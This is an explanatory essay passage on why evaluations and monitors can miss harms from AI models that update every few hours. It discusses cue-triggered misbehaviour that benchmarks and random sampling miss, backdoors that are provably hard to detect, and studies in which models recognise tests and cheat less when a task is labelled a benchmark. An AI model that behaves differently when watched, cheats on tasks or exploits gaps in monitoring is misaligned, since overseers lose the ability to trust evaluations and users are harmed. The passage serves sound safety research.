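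A coding assistant that learns from the edits users keep could receive a similar mixture, because beginners keep some insecure code. The experiments don't show that the same thing would happen, since their models learned by imitating prepared examples, not from user feedback. But they do show why a general benchmark can miss the result of such training. The benchmark's questions lack the cue, as they did for the simulated chatbot that targeted gullible users.

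Random samples of real conversations can miss it too. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves in 8.7% of those. At 100 million conversations a day, this would harm about 870 people. A sample of 700,000 would contain about six cases, fewer than the ten that OpenAI's audit was assumed to need. A monitor who knew the cue could find about nine cases by replaying 100 conversations that contain it.

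The best way to search for unknown cues is to run both checkpoints on the same conversation openings. Grouping the openings by topic, wording or format then gives a fair comparison, because neither checkpoint has influenced them. More data and better embeddings help this search find more cues, but can't guarantee that it finds them all. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find.

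A model can respond to the fact that it is being tested. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Models may also recognise a test without revealing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

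There is some early evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that they could complete by cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

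Anthropic's audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

An A/B test on real users largely avoids this problem because the conversations are real. The risk is greater for other checks, such as benchmarks before release and trials with paid testers, because their requests may look artificial.

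### Updates that arrive faster than the evidence

Suppose a small slice supplies results from 20 people in each arm every five hours, and the operator also releases a checkpoint every five hours. The table shows how long a single planned test against a holdout would take to reach 80% power if the slice's success rate was 80% before the loss and the loss persists across checkpoints.

| Loss (points) | Users needed per arm | Checkpoints in that time | Time |
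|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 20 hours |
| 5 | 1,100 | 55 | 11 days |
| 1 | 26,000 | 1,300 | 9 months |

Even the largest of these losses would be detected only after the checkpoint that caused it had been replaced. Releasing checkpoints more often increases the number that could have caused the loss, though it doesn't delay detection. Cursor reports that for Tab, its code-completion model, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At two hours per checkpoint, ten would be released before the test could detect a 20-point loss.

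Evaluation methods designed for occasional releases don't suit systems that update every few hours. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against traffic from the second and third weeks after release. A system updated every five hours would have replaced its checkpoint more than 30 times before that period began and about 100 times before it ended.

Personalised models would make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If an organisation has 200 developers, split evenly between two arms, a test can reliably detect only an average loss of about 18 points or more across the whole organisation. For a smaller group within it, the smallest detectable loss would be larger.

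More users or a larger holdout would shorten the wait. The operator can also release updates less often, but Jackson and colleagues explain that short cycles keep the training data close to what the current model would produce, and that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. One compromise is to keep training at full speed but give new checkpoints to the most vulnerable slices only after a week of testing on consenting members. This protects only people the operator can identify.

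### What live traffic makes easier

Large losses in groups that someone has named are the easiest harms to detect, and they include some of the worst. In the running example, the operator only had to compute one more success rate to detect the harm. Many monitoring failures are probably like this and can be fixed without better statistics.

Real conversations are also better evidence than tests designed to provoke failures. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared how well each predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations gave the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. Estimates from recent conversations were off by an average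 factor of 1.75, and those from a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by 2.44. The paper still recommends adversarial tests for rare, severe failures, since its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Live traffic has a similar advantage for behaviour that depends on a cue, because the logs contain conversations with any cue that many users produce, and a cue that no user produces harms no user. The remaining danger comes from cues that few people use, or that nobody uses until an attacker discovers them.

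Jones and colleagues suggest using their method during deployment to track the highest probability of a harmful reply among users' actual requests. If that probability starts to climb, the operator can act before any harmful reply occurs. Using current requests also reduces the risk of basing the forecast on outdated ones. The operator would have to track small groups separately, because the riskiest requests overall may come from users outside them.
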